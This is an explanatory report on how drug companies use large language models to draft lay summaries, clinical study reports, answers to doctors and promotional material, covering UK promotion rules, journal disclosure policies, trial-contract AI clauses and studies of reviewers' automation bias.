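Human-written lay summaries are a low standard for comparison. In *Using artificial intelligence to expedite and enhance plain language summary abstract writing*, McMinn, Grant and colleagues (2025) compared 48 published one-page summaries by medical writers with versions from a purpose-built system that included GPT-3.5. The human versions averaged about a 12th-grade reading level and the system's about 9th grade. Two experts gave the system's drafts an average of 4.55 out of 5 for quality, but nobody rated the human versions in that part of the study.

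Cochrane reviews combine the evidence from many studies, and each has a published plain-language summary. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, write new summaries for 18 reviews from their abstracts. Eleven laypeople and two Cochrane editors then rated the new and published summaries without knowing which was which. They considered the ChatGPT version good enough to submit in 64% of assessments and the human version in 36%.

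The editors also found that ChatGPT described the limitations of the evidence adequately in 23 of 36 assessments, compared with 13 of 36 for the human summaries. This is encouraging because leaving out limitations is close to the fault Peters and Chin-Yee measured. The long prompt, which followed Cochrane's writing guidance, probably helped. Earlier versions of the prompt had led ChatGPT to fabricate content, leave out information or change its meaning.

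The raters did not score factual accuracy, and nobody tested whether readers understood the summaries. The two editors were coauthors of the study. A summary can also explain the limitations well under a headline that does not reflect them.

McMinn and colleagues also measured how much time a model's draft saves once the time spent correcting it is counted. Ten experienced medical writers produced 60 one-page summaries of research abstracts, some from scratch and some by revising a model's draft. They reported how long each summary took to reach what they considered a good first draft.

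| Starting point | Average time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Blank page | 165 minutes | |
| Draft from ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 115 minutes | 30%, not statistically significant |
| Draft from the purpose-built system | 98 minutes | 41% |

The writers made an average of about 1,570 single-character changes to each draft from the purpose-built system. If the drafts were about 450 words long, or roughly 2,700 characters, that is more than one change for every two characters. Experts who did not know how each text had been produced rated the AI-assisted summaries higher in quality than the unassisted ones.

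The authors work for the software company Sorcero, the drug company UCB and the communications agency Lumanity, so an independent repeat would be useful. The task was also much smaller than writing a lay summary under EU law, which has to cover all ten elements and usually draws on a full trial report. The 67 minutes saved count only the writer's time, because the study stopped at a first draft, before the physician, statistician, compliance staff and patients had read it. A draft that reads smoothly but has lost "over 12 weeks" could take up some of that time during their review.

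## Publications, answers to doctors and promotional material

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the arthritis tablet might read about it in a journal article, ask the company a question or see an advertisement. The company could use one LLM to draft the article, the answer and the advertisement from the same trial report, but different rules apply to each.

Journal articles and the abstracts, posters and talks at medical congresses report research to other specialists. When a doctor asks a company an unprompted question about a medicine, the company's medical information department replies, often with a scientific response document, which is a referenced summary of the evidence on that question.

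In the UK, drug companies follow a code of practice from their trade association, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI). The ABPI (2024) edition took effect in October 2024, and the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) handles complaints under it. PMCPA's *Social media principles* defines promotion as any activity by a company, or with its authority, that promotes the prescription, supply, sale or use of its medicines. This covers more than advertisements, and even naming a product next to the disease it treats is likely to count.

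### Where a company may use a true sentence

Suppose the regulator has approved the tablet for rheumatoid arthritis only. A later trial tests it in psoriatic arthritis, a joint disease linked to psoriasis, and the company's model writes: "In 80 adults with psoriatic arthritis, average pain fell by 18 points over 12 weeks with the tablet and by 9 points with placebo." The sentence is true, but it describes off-label use, meaning use the regulator has not approved. Doctors may prescribe a medicine off-label, but the company may not promote it for that use because the UK code requires promotion to be consistent with the marketing authorisation.

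| Where the sentence appears | May the company use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article on the trial | Yes | It reports research, alongside the methods, side effects and limitations |
| Reply to a doctor who asked about psoriatic arthritis | Yes | It answers the question |
| Reply to a doctor who asked about side effects in rheumatoid arthritis | No | It goes beyond the question |
| Advertisement for doctors | No | It promotes an unapproved use |
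| Public social media post about the article | Probably not | It is likely to count as promotion |

The two replies differ because the code exempts answers to enquiries from the rules on promotion only under certain conditions. PMCPA (2025) lets companies draft answers to common questions in advance, but each answer must relate "directly and solely" to the enquiry and must not look like promotional material. The last row follows a European industry code. According to PMCPA's *Types of content*, a company that uses public social media to alert health professionals to a new study of its medicine is probably promoting the medicine.

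An LLM that tries to be helpful could easily break the rule about replies. A doctor who asks about side effects might well be interested in the psoriatic arthritis result, and mentioning it would be natural in ordinary conversation. The model may also lack a fact that determines which rules apply. A question doesn't count as unsolicited if a sales representative encouraged the doctor to write in, but the doctor's email probably wouldn't mention the representative.

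The code also requires information within the approved use to be accurate, balanced and not misleading. For example, the claim "The tablet reduces pain in rheumatoid arthritis" could be accurate and within the approved use, but an advertisement that printed it in large type and put the liver injuries in a footnote would not be balanced.

### How reviewers check a claim

Companies look for these problems in medical, legal and regulatory review. The medical reviewer, usually a physician or pharmacist, checks whether the evidence supports each claim and whether a busy doctor would interpret the claim correctly. The regulatory reviewer compares the text with the approved product information and checks that it includes the required safety statements. The legal reviewer looks for claims that could lead to a lawsuit, such as an unfair comparison with a competitor's drug, and checks that the company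 has permission to reproduce figures. These duties overlap, and companies divide them differently.

The writer normally attaches a reference to every claim and highlights the passage or table that supports it, so that the reviewer can open the reference and check the claim against it. A fabricated reference is fairly easy to catch because the reviewer cannot open it, but a real article that does not support the claim takes longer to catch because the reviewer has to read it.

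A claim can match its reference and still be unfit to publish. An advertisement might state that patients on the tablet "found it easier to climb stairs" and link to a table that supports this. If climbing stairs was one of 20 items on a questionnaire and the other 19 showed no difference, the result could easily be due to chance. A model could compare the sentence with the table, but the medical reviewer has to ask why the company picked that item.

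### Three accurate ways to report one result

The choice of numbers raises a similar problem. Suppose that in a one-year trial, 2% of patients on placebo went to hospital with a flare, compared with 1% of those on the tablet. The company can describe the difference in three ways:

- relative reduction = (2% − 1%) / 2% = 50%
- absolute reduction = 2% − 1% = 1 percentage point
- number needed to treat = 1 / 0.01 = 100 patients for a year to avoid one admission

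All three statements are accurate, but "halves hospital admissions" sounds the most impressive. It would be equally true if admissions had fallen from 20% to 10%, in which case treating only ten patients would avoid one admission. A doctor who sees only the 50% figure cannot tell how large the absolute reduction was.

Harms should be reported in the same way. If serious liver injury occurred in 0.1% of patients on placebo and 0.3% on the tablet, the risk tripled, which is a rise of 0.2 percentage points. An advertisement that claimed "50% fewer admissions" and "0.2 points more liver injury" would be misleading even though both figures are correct, because it gives the benefit in relative terms and the harm in absolute terms. A fairer version would report ten fewer admissions and two more liver injuries per 1,000 patients treated for a year. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on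 how long the hospital stays were and whether the livers recovered.

The statistician would also ask how large the trial was. With 1,000 people in each group, 20 on placebo and 10 on the tablet went to hospital. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a 76% reduction to a 6% increase. "Halves" describes what happened to these patients, but the trial does not establish that the tablet prevents any admissions. With 10,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from a 61% to a 37% reduction, which supports the claim much better.

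The right figure also depends on which patients the doctor is asking about. A doctor might ask about patients so ill that 10% of them go to hospital each year. If the tablet halved their risk too, the doctor would need to treat only 20 of them for a year to avoid one admission. Whether it would halve their risk is a medical judgement, because the trial may have included few such patients.

Much of this checking follows rules, and a company could give that part to a model. The rules could require an absolute figure beside every relative one and the same format for benefits and harms. A model might apply them more consistently than a reviewer who has already read dozens of pages that day. But these rules don't determine whether hospital admissions belong in the headline when the trial's main endpoint was pain.

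### Who signs for promotional material

In June 2025, PMCPA said that using AI in this kind of review does not change the requirements or relieve a company of any of its responsibilities. It said companies should have policies, train their staff and assess the risks of their particular use. The panel that judges complaints about material involving AI may consider how the company governed the AI.

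The code also requires a nominated signatory to certify promotional material in its final form, after which nobody may change it. PMCPA states that a company cannot meet such requirements with AI alone. A company could still use a model to check references or flag missing safety text before the signatory reads the piece.

The words "final form" are harder to apply when a company wants a model to write a different email for each doctor. Every new wording would be a new final form, so a signatory would have to certify each one, and much of the saving would disappear. The company could instead have the model choose from complete emails that a signatory has already certified. Someone would still need to check that the model chose suitably, since an email written for rheumatologists may not suit a family doctor.

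### Authorship and disclosure in journals

No company signatory can take over the authors' responsibility for a journal article. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept AI tools as authors. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* explains that a chatbot cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. The people who used it are responsible for everything they submit and should not cite AI-generated text as a primary source.

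Authors should disclose their use of AI at submission, in both the cover letter and the article. Not doing so may count as misconduct in some circumstances. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section called *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* to its recommendations. There, ICMJE asks authors, reviewers and editors to state which tool they used and what they used it for. It also tells reviewers and editors not to upload a manuscript to an AI system if the manuscript's confidentiality cannot be assured, unless the authors explicitly agree.

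Another change from January may matter as much for AI-drafted articles, although it isn't about AI. ICMJE (2026) now recommends that all authors be able to review the data behind the results, and that research agreements for sponsored studies expressly give authors this access. Without it, authors accept responsibility for claims they cannot check. If a model drafts the article on the arthritis trial and writes that the tablet "was well tolerated", a hospital rheumatologist named as an author can compare that phrase with the draft's own table of side effects. But if the table leaves out patients who stopped treatment early because they felt sick, the rheumatologist can discover this only from the underlying data.

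The International Society for Medical Publication Professionals (ISMPP) represents many of the people who write and manage such articles for drug companies. In its position statement, which The Publication Plan's *AI in medical publishing* (2023) summarises, the society recognised AI's potential value but called for human oversight and responsible use. It published fuller guidance in September 2025. According to The Publication Plan's *ISMPP Enhanced AI Guidance* (2026), the main considerations when using AI are company policy, disclosure, academic integrity and confidentiality, and human oversight.

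ISMPP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also offers writers a checklist for using AI to turn a study report into a manuscript. The checklist starts with the minutes of the project's kick-off call, which is sensible. If the authors agree on the call to present the result as modest but the AI-written minutes omit this, the model may later draft a much more confident article from those minutes.

ISMPP's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Questions and Answers* takes the view that peer reviewers should also know about the use of AI. A member had asked whether knowing would bias them. The concern is reasonable, because authors who expect a harsher review have a reason to disclose less. The rules are still developing, and ISMPP's *AI Policies in Medical Publications* (2026) announced a survey in February on how companies are adapting, partly to find out where they need more guidance.

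Individual journals can be stricter. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA now forbids authors to generate references with AI. It also tells them not to use AI to write opinion pieces or letters to the editor, and requires a specific disclosure in the acknowledgments. Generative models are known to produce bad references, which explains the ban, but an editor could enforce it only by noticing one. As with consent forms, readers can't tell from disclosure alone whether anyone checked the text.

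### Tests on answers to doctors

Companies write far more answers to doctors than journal articles, so the possible time savings are larger. In *Creation of Scientific Response Documents for Addressing Product Medical Information Inquiries*, Lau, Bisht and colleagues (2025) surveyed 16 members of phactMI, a consortium of drug companies' medical information departments. The average department wrote 614 new response documents a year and updated 1,352. A new document took 8.3 hours on average and an update 3.8, which comes to roughly 10,000 hours a year. A 2018 survey reported 31 and 21 hours, so any estimate of time saved depends heavily on which survey is used as the baseline.

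Respondents ranked the paraphrasing of studies as the most time-consuming step, followed by checking the paraphrased text against the source publications and checking the finished document. The last of these includes making sure that the document cites the right articles. If a model does the paraphrasing, people still have to do both checks.

The team then built a drafting system in stages. People labelled sentences from published drug trials by topic, such as side effects or efficacy, and used them to train simple classifiers that found relevant sentences in new text. A summarising model condensed the passages, and GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, paraphrased the summary. Staff corrected the output by hand between stages.

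The classifiers were better at finding sentences about treatment than sentences about efficacy or endpoints. Given one sentence about treatment and one about something else, the treatment classifier would rank the treatment sentence higher about 85% of the time. The equivalent figure was 70% for efficacy and 67% for endpoints, while guessing would give 50%. The system was therefore weakest at finding the results, which doctors are most likely to ask about.

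One published example shows what a summary can lose. The original passage, from a trial of two diabetes drugs, reported serious adverse events in 16 patients on sitagliptin and 11 on glimepiride. The investigator attributed one of these events to sitagliptin, a dangerously low platelet count in a 61-year-old woman who had to leave the study. The passage also reported that side effects were more frequent overall with glimepiride, mainly because more patients on it had low blood sugar.

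The summary kept the 16 and the 11 but left out the woman, who had sitagliptin's one drug-related serious event, and the low blood sugar results, which showed the drug's main advantage over glimepiride. GPT-3 then paraphrased the summary, so it never received the missing facts. Every number in the result was correct, and a reviewer who compared each sentence with its reference would have found little wrong. Lau and colleagues use the example to illustrate paraphrasing and do not discuss the omission.

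Their automatic scores would not have reliably detected it either. One measured similarity of meaning and the other measured shared wording, and neither gives extra weight to a serious side effect. Three human reviewers also disagreed about which paraphrases were useful. One consistently preferred those closest to the original in both meaning and wording, and another had no clear preference.

The study gives no error rate for complete answers and does not measure how much time the system saved. The study, several of whose authors work for drug companies, concludes that the tool cannot yet produce a response document and that using LLMs for this work without considerable human intervention is "highly risky". GPT-3 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably omit fewer facts from a short passage, but nobody seems to have repeated the test with one.

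More recent studies come from hospital and university pharmacists rather than companies. Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) describes one by Ipema and colleagues, who gave five chatbots 30 questions that drug information pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the replies out of 25 for qualities such as whether they were complete and free of false information. OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians that draws on medical literature, averaged 17.82 and ChatGPT 15.72. The drug information pharmacists' answers scored significantly higher than any chatbot's, although the scorers, as pharmacists themselves, may prefer answers written the way they would write them.

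The choice of tool made a larger difference in a second study covered by Pharmacy Times, which tested answers about doses of long-acting injections for psychosis. OpenEvidence was right 95% of the time, with one wrong answer, while ChatGPT was right 40% of the time. Most errors across the four tools concerned what to do after a patient misses a dose, which is more complicated than starting treatment.

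Other tests are older than their publication dates suggest. *A real‐world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries* (Yorkston, Borrie and Chin, 2026) put 20 real questions to Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini in January and May 2024. In the first round, only four of Copilot's answers and two of Gemini's were complete enough to start managing the patient with no risk of harm. Most of the others were incomplete, but none carried a high risk of harm. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three blinded evaluators all preferred physicians' answers to those of ChatGPT 3.5 on 70 real questions from 2023. *Artificial Intelligence for Medicines Information*, a 2026 scoping review, found only five studies that directly assessed accuracy.

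A good score in these tests would not show that a company could send the answer. A hospital pharmacist who is asked about a patient with psoriatic arthritis can recommend a competitor's drug, or suggest the tablet off-label if nothing else has worked. If the tablet's manufacturer suggested that off-label use, it could count as promoting an unapproved use. The pharmacists in the study by Ipema and colleagues included relevance in their scoring, but none of these studies tested whether an answer would pass a company's own review.

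Published tests of LLMs that check promotional claims are even harder to find, although companies are already asking the PMCPA about using AI for this. The PMCPA publishes its rulings on complaints, so a company could build a test from them. The company would give a model the advertisements without the rulings, then count the breaches it found and the acceptable claims it flagged. The hardest cases would be advertisements in which every number was correct.

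## How companies organise the review of AI-written documents

The journal article, the answer to a doctor and the advertisement would all draw on the clinical study report (CSR), the full account of a trial's methods and results that the sponsor prepares for regulators. CSRs suit LLM drafting because most of the facts are already in the protocol and the statisticians' tables. At Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of Ozempic, a CSR can run to 300 pages, and staff writers used to average 2.3 reports a year.

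Most published figures on this work come from drug companies and the firms that sell them software or advice, and these figures measure time much more often than errors.

### What Merck and Novo Nordisk report

Merck (MSD outside the US and Canada) built its drafting tool with the consultancy McKinsey. According to Merck (2025), the average time to produce a "fully human reviewed" first draft fell from 180 hours to 80. McKinsey says the software generates a draft in five minutes, so nearly all of the 80 hours is presumably human work. Merck does not mention the later rounds of comments and approval.

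Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a supplier's case study of Novo Nordisk's NovoScribe system, reports what looks like a much larger reduction in time, from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

| | Merck | Novo Nordisk |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the figures | Merck, and McKinsey as co-developer | Anthropic, which supplies the model |
| Time before | 180 hours | More than 10 weeks |
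| Time after | 80 hours | 10 minutes |
| Does the new time include human review? | Yes, of the first draft | No |
| Errors | Half as many, with no counts | No figures |

The same case study quotes a Novo Nordisk director who says Claude cut writing time by 90%, after which people review and approve the documents. A 90% cut would reduce ten weeks to one week, not ten minutes, so the two figures must measure different things. The ten minutes may be only the time the software runs. A news item reposted by Futu News instead gives the original time as about 15 weeks and says three writers now do work that once involved more than 50.

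Estimates of time saved are much larger when they leave out review. Suppose a report takes ten weeks to write and six to review and approve. Cutting the writing to ten minutes would shorten the process from 16 weeks to six, a saving of about 63%. Anthropic also says that review cycles have halved, which would bring the total down to three weeks. It attributes faster approval to reviewers' growing satisfaction with the drafts. Better drafts would speed up approval, but so would reviewers coming to trust the system and reading less closely.

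Yseop, which sells similar software, gives a more modest estimate. One of its executives told Drug Discovery and Development that the saving in drafting a CSR is typically around 30% but can reach 50% to 70%.

Merck's error figure is hard to interpret because it combines mistakes in data, messaging, citations, terminology and typography. If typing errors fell from 30 to ten per draft while wrong numbers stayed at ten, the total would halve but the data would be no more accurate. Merck also does not say who counted the errors, or whether they counted them before or after the writers made corrections.

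Those corrections can cancel out the time saved. Louise Lind Skov, who leads this work at Novo Nordisk, said that fixing early AI tools' mistakes sometimes took longer than rewriting from scratch, according to Futu News.

### An outside test of Merck's tool

AI Verify Foundation's *Clinical Study Report Authoring* (2025) describes a test of iRAP, an MSD tool that appears to be the one Merck announced. Resaro, an independent testing company, checked a draft CSR for statements that the source documents did not support and for important facts that it misrepresented or omitted. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, compared each passage with its source, and people then examined the passages it flagged.

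They found GPT-4o-mini generally reliable, but the AI Verify Foundation gives no error rate for iRAP itself. People checked only what the model had flagged, so the test could show whether those flags were justified but not how many errors the model had missed.

The test also covered only one trial, and Resaro could not obtain that trial's original protocol and tables, so it rebuilt them from the report that iRAP had generated. Comparing the report with these rebuilt documents can reveal a paragraph that contradicts a table elsewhere in the report, but it is a poor way to find omissions. If the arthritis report left out a patient with liver failure, the rebuilt documents would too, and the comparison would not reveal the omission.

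No independent test of either company's system with a 2026 model appears to be public.

### One report, from its sources to the signature

Merck and Novo Nordisk describe the start of the process better than the end. The consultancy Deloitte has published a proposal for a fuller workflow. *From complexity to cohesion*, a pharmaphorum article by employees of the trial-services company IQVIA, adds ideas about records.

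| Control | What the companies document | What others recommend or describe |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sources | Merck's authors select the protocol and results tables; Novo Nordisk uses retrieval and text that experts have approved | Deloitte: a standard store of data and content |
| Fixed template | Merck: 14 sections and a library of standard prompts | Deloitte: the writer chooses a template |
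| Links from the draft to its sources | Neither mentions them | The 2025 working group on lay summaries |
| Writer's check | Merck: medical writers review and edit; Novo Nordisk mentions human review but not who does it | Deloitte: writers review drafts together |
| Specialist review | Neither describes it | Deloitte: safety, statistics and science |
| Quality control | Merck: the software validates its draft | Deloitte: people resolve all comments before release |
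| Named sign-off | Novo Nordisk mentions approval but not who gives it | Deloitte: a release step, with no named person |
| Version record | Neither mentions one | pharmaphorum: version checks and a history of automated decisions, for trial files |

A gap in the middle column doesn't mean that the company skips the step. Both companies had specialists and signatories before they had LLMs, and they had little reason to describe those roles in a press release.

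The arthritis trial shows what each review control can catch. Suppose 291 people entered each group and 240 in each finished treatment. The statistician's team produces two tables. The first covers everyone who entered the trial and shows flares in 87 people on placebo and 58 on the tablet, a reduction of 33%. The second covers only those who finished treatment and shows flares in 66 people on placebo and 36 on the tablet, a reduction of 45%.

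Both tables are approved sources. The model writes that the tablet reduced flares by 45% and links the sentence to the second table. The medical writer follows the link and confirms the arithmetic. The statistician, however, knows that the protocol names the first analysis as the main one, because people may stop treatment early when a drug isn't working. A template that specified which table to use for each section would have prevented the mistake, if a statistician had helped to write it.

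The physician looks for medical problems that a check against the database can miss. For example, the draft might say that a patient left the trial "for personal reasons", which matches the database, but the physician may notice that the patient had two abnormal liver tests the week before and ask the hospital what happened.

When a hospital later corrects a record and the 58 flares become 59, quality control staff have to find every paragraph that used the old figure. This is easy if a version record shows which version of the table the model used for each paragraph. But when the model regenerates a paragraph, it may also change words unrelated to the correction, so the writer should compare the whole paragraph with the version reviewers approved. The person who signs the report needs to know that these checks cover the final version.

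Novo Nordisk reduces this repeated checking by reusing approved passages. According to Futu News, when an expert approves Claude's clinical definition of obesity, staff tell Claude to use it in later documents on obesity trials. This saves reviewers from reading a slightly different definition each time, but it also repeats any mistake in the approved one. A definition that suits adults may also be wrong for a trial in teenagers, because doctors compare a teenager's weight with that of others of the same age and sex. Someone has to record where each approved passage applies.

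### Agents that carry out several steps

In these CSR systems, the model produces a draft and a person reads it. An AI agent can carry out several steps, such as reading a protocol, filling in a database and updating other documents, without a person checking the work in between.

Medable, which sells software for running trials, has moved towards AI agents over two years. Buntz (2026), in *Medable’s Digital Data Flow Agent focuses on protocol translation*, recounts that in January 2024 the company used AI to turn a protocol into a phone app for collecting participants' questionnaire answers in about 25 languages. Its chief executive, Michelle Longmire, said then that Medable used AI only for low-risk "rote human tasks", and not to interpret data.

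Medable now advertises "agentic clinical development". Its 2026 Digital Data Flow Agent converts a protocol into structured data, so a later amendment can update connected documents and systems without anyone retyping it. The company sees room for "much more self-driving agents" in the longer term.

AI agents have changed the work less than the advertising suggests. Andrew Mackinnon, a Medable executive, says the agents mainly do administrative tasks that are similar from one trial to the next. The larger change is in how much one person can supervise. Mackinnon says that with agents he could handle 100 sites across five studies instead of ten sites across two. In a 40-hour week, that would reduce the time for each site from four hours to 24 minutes, so the supervisor would have to rely on samples and on whatever the agents flag.

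Review should also move earlier, so that a person checks the structured data against the protocol before the agent passes them on, as with InformGen's tables. Suppose the arthritis protocol requires liver tests at weeks 2, 4 and 8, but mentions week 8 only in a footnote, which the agent misses. The visit calendar, the app's reminders and the data-entry forms would then all omit the week 8 test, and comparing them with each other would not reveal the error because they would agree. After an amendment, the reviewer also needs a list of everything the agent changed.

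Veeva, another software supplier, announced a platform of agents called Falcon in May 2026, and the first customers are due to get access in November. According to Buntz, its tasks include handling correspondence with regulators, and filing and checking the trial master file, the records that show how the sponsor ran a trial. Falcon will also sort reports of side effects by urgency.

Sorting reports of side effects takes judgment, because the agent has to interpret what a doctor or patient has written. If it puts a report of yellowing skin, a possible sign of liver damage, in the routine queue, someone who reviews only the urgent cases may see it too late. A company could require the agent to send every such report to a physician, and have people check a sample of the routine queue for dangers the rule doesn't cover.

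The IQVIA employees describe a system in which one agent coordinates the others and some agents check the documents for problems such as missing pages, duplicates and invalid electronic signatures. For consent forms, they want human oversight at every stage. For trial master files, which can involve millions of documents a year, they describe people giving guidance and feedback and changing the rules. These people mostly supervise the process instead of approving each document.

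They also say that stored "reasoning traces" make each automated decision explainable. A log of the files an agent opened and changed would help to investigate a mistake. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it can be plausible but have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Neither Buntz nor the IQVIA employees give error rates for any of these products.

### What hospitals and sponsors may put into an AI tool

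Someone has to decide which documents an agent or a drafting tool may read. A trial involves confidential information, such as the sponsor's unpublished protocol and the hospital's recruitment figures. In the UK, a commercial sponsor and a National Health Service (NHS) hospital normally sign a standard contract called the model Clinical Trial Agreement. The Health Research Authority, which helps to regulate research in the NHS, released an August 2026 version with new terms on AI.

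The April 2026 version of the UK's model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA) introduced a rule that neither the sponsor nor the hospital may use the other's confidential information in an AI tool without written consent. IRAS's *Guidance on the use of Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA)* (2026) describes one exception in that version, which let the sponsor or its contractor use the hospital's information in a "Secure AI Tool". According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *UK Model Clinical Trial Agreements* (2026), the August version extends this exception to hospitals and adds another for AI features built into business office software, if the supplier's terms forbid using the data to train a publicly available AI tool.

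A Secure AI Tool has to meet four conditions at once:

1. It encrypts the information, controls access to it and keeps it separate from public AI systems.
2. The receiving party's own confidentiality, security and compliance rules govern the tool.
3. Nobody uses the information to train or improve a publicly available AI tool.
4. The information stays in the receiving party's controlled environment and does not reach other third parties.

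For the arthritis trial, the two versions would work roughly as follows.

| Use of the other side's confidential information | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse pastes the protocol into a free public chatbot | Needs consent | Needs consent |
| A nurse summarises the protocol with the AI in the hospital's office software, which meets the conditions | Needs consent | Allowed |
| The hospital searches the protocol with a Secure AI Tool | Needs consent | Allowed |
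| The sponsor analyses the hospital's recruitment figures with a Secure AI Tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| The sponsor's AI tool sends those figures to another company | Needs consent | Needs consent |

IRAS's *Templates for supporting documents* tells sponsors not to use the April version for agreements with new hospitals after 30 November 2026. Existing agreements remain valid, so two hospitals in the same trial may have different rules. For example, a nurse might need the sponsor's consent to summarise the protocol with office software at one hospital but not at the other.

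The exceptions do not let either side use the information for new purposes. Crowell & Moring also advise sponsors to check their contracts with other companies. If the arthritis sponsor's licence for the tablet forbade putting the tablet's data into AI tools, the hospital's permitted use could conflict with that licence. The sponsor could not easily set a stricter rule for the hospital, because the UK health services expect both sides to use the standard contract unchanged.

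A tool can meet all four conditions and still write a wrong summary. Oversight also includes controlling what staff enter into the tool, because some harm happens before there is any output to review. Once a nurse pastes the protocol into a public chatbot, the sponsor has lost control of the document, even if the nurse deletes the reply.

An AI tool could compromise blinding, the practice of keeping patients and staff from knowing who is taking the placebo. If the tool can search the list of treatment assignments, one answer could reveal a patient's treatment to the physician who assesses her pain. Correcting the answer would not make the physician forget it. Employees of IQVIA suggest building in safeguards against this.

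Knowing the inputs also makes the output easier to check. If the model received only the final tables, a writer can check every number in the draft against them. If it could also search old slides and interim results, a wrong number might have come from any of these sources.

Tight control can also hinder checking. Because access to Merck's data was limited, Resaro had to rebuild its source documents from the report it was testing. Obtaining the approvals took about two weeks, as long as preparing the data and running the tests combined. A better test would require Merck to let the testers see the original protocol and tables, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement like those it already signs with hospitals.

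## Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

Every check on the arthritis report depends on someone noticing that a statement is wrong or missing. Reviewers are less likely to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have led them to reject it. Several experiments have measured this bias in medical diagnosis, where researchers can plant errors in an AI system's advice and see how doctors' answers change.

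### Physicians who received flawed advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan. Forty-four took part between June and August 2025, after 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary references and recommendations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One group saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

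Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Trust or Verify?* predates the results, which appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
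| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of bad advice on physicians who read it. Three of the six cases had no planted error. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points. Also, only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

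The Pakistani trial had no group without AI advice, however, so part of the gap may be the benefit of good advice instead of the harm from bad advice. The trial was also small, and its results are a preprint. In an older study reported by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians working alone were 73.0% accurate. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 points with an ordinary AI model's predictions and fell by 11.3 points with those of a systematically wrong model, so bad advice can make clinicians less accurate than no advice.

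Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a model's errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

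Physicians can also miss a model's error when the data in front of them contradict it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed physicians an AI system's classification of patients alongside the results of a treatment. In one experiment the treatment worked equally well in both groups of patients, and in the other it did not work in either. The physicians trusted the erroneous classification in both experiments, and in the second they did not realise that the treatment was useless.

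### How far diagnosis resembles document review

A physician reviewing an LLM's diagnosis and a medical writer reviewing an LLM's draft both have to decide whether to accept fluent text by checking it against evidence. The task in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues is especially similar to reading a trial report, because the physicians had to judge from outcomes whether a treatment worked.

The writer has some advantages over the physicians. Her job is to find errors, whereas theirs was to make a diagnosis. She can usually look up the right answer, such as the number of clinic visits in the protocol, and colleagues will read the draft after her. But she may have 300 pages to check instead of six short cases, and far fewer than half of the passages will contain a serious error.

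The 14-point difference shows that qualified people with relevant training can accept plausible mistakes, which is a good reason for a company to measure how often its own reviewers do so. It is not an estimate of how many errors a document reviewer misses.

Some evidence from ordinary clinical work is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A computer classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the physicians with the chatbot had not simply adopted its text. But this similarity does not show whether a physician would have caught a wrong statement from the chatbot.

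### Why a careful reader misses errors

A reviewer who reads the draft first tends to check the statements in it and may never ask what it should have contained. Suppose the arthritis report describes a patient's fall as an accident unrelated to the tablet. The reviewer confirms the date, the patient's age and the broken wrist. If she had read the patient's record first, she might have noticed that his blood pressure was low that morning and wondered whether the tablet had made him faint.

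When a model omits something, reviewers have no text to question, as with the diabetes drug summary that left out a serious side effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow bad advice, from omission errors, in which they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

Reviewers can also become less vigilant when errors are rare. If five of 500 statements in a draft are wrong, a reviewer will read 99 correct statements for each wrong one and may start to skim. In the mammogram experiment, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. They did not test how much this contributed to the later mistakes.

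If reviewers check a better model's work less carefully, the finished document could improve by less than the model's error rate suggests. Suppose an old model made ten errors per document and reviewers caught 70% of them, leaving three. If a new model makes four errors but reviewers catch only 40%, 2.4 remain, so the finished document has only 20% fewer errors even though the model makes 60% fewer.

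Reviewers check less when they are short of time. Opening the source for each of 500 statements would take more than eight hours at one minute per statement. A reviewer with two hours could check 120 and would have to trust the rest. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify. The unchecked statements may therefore be the ones that are hard to verify, such as a percentage that depends on three tables.

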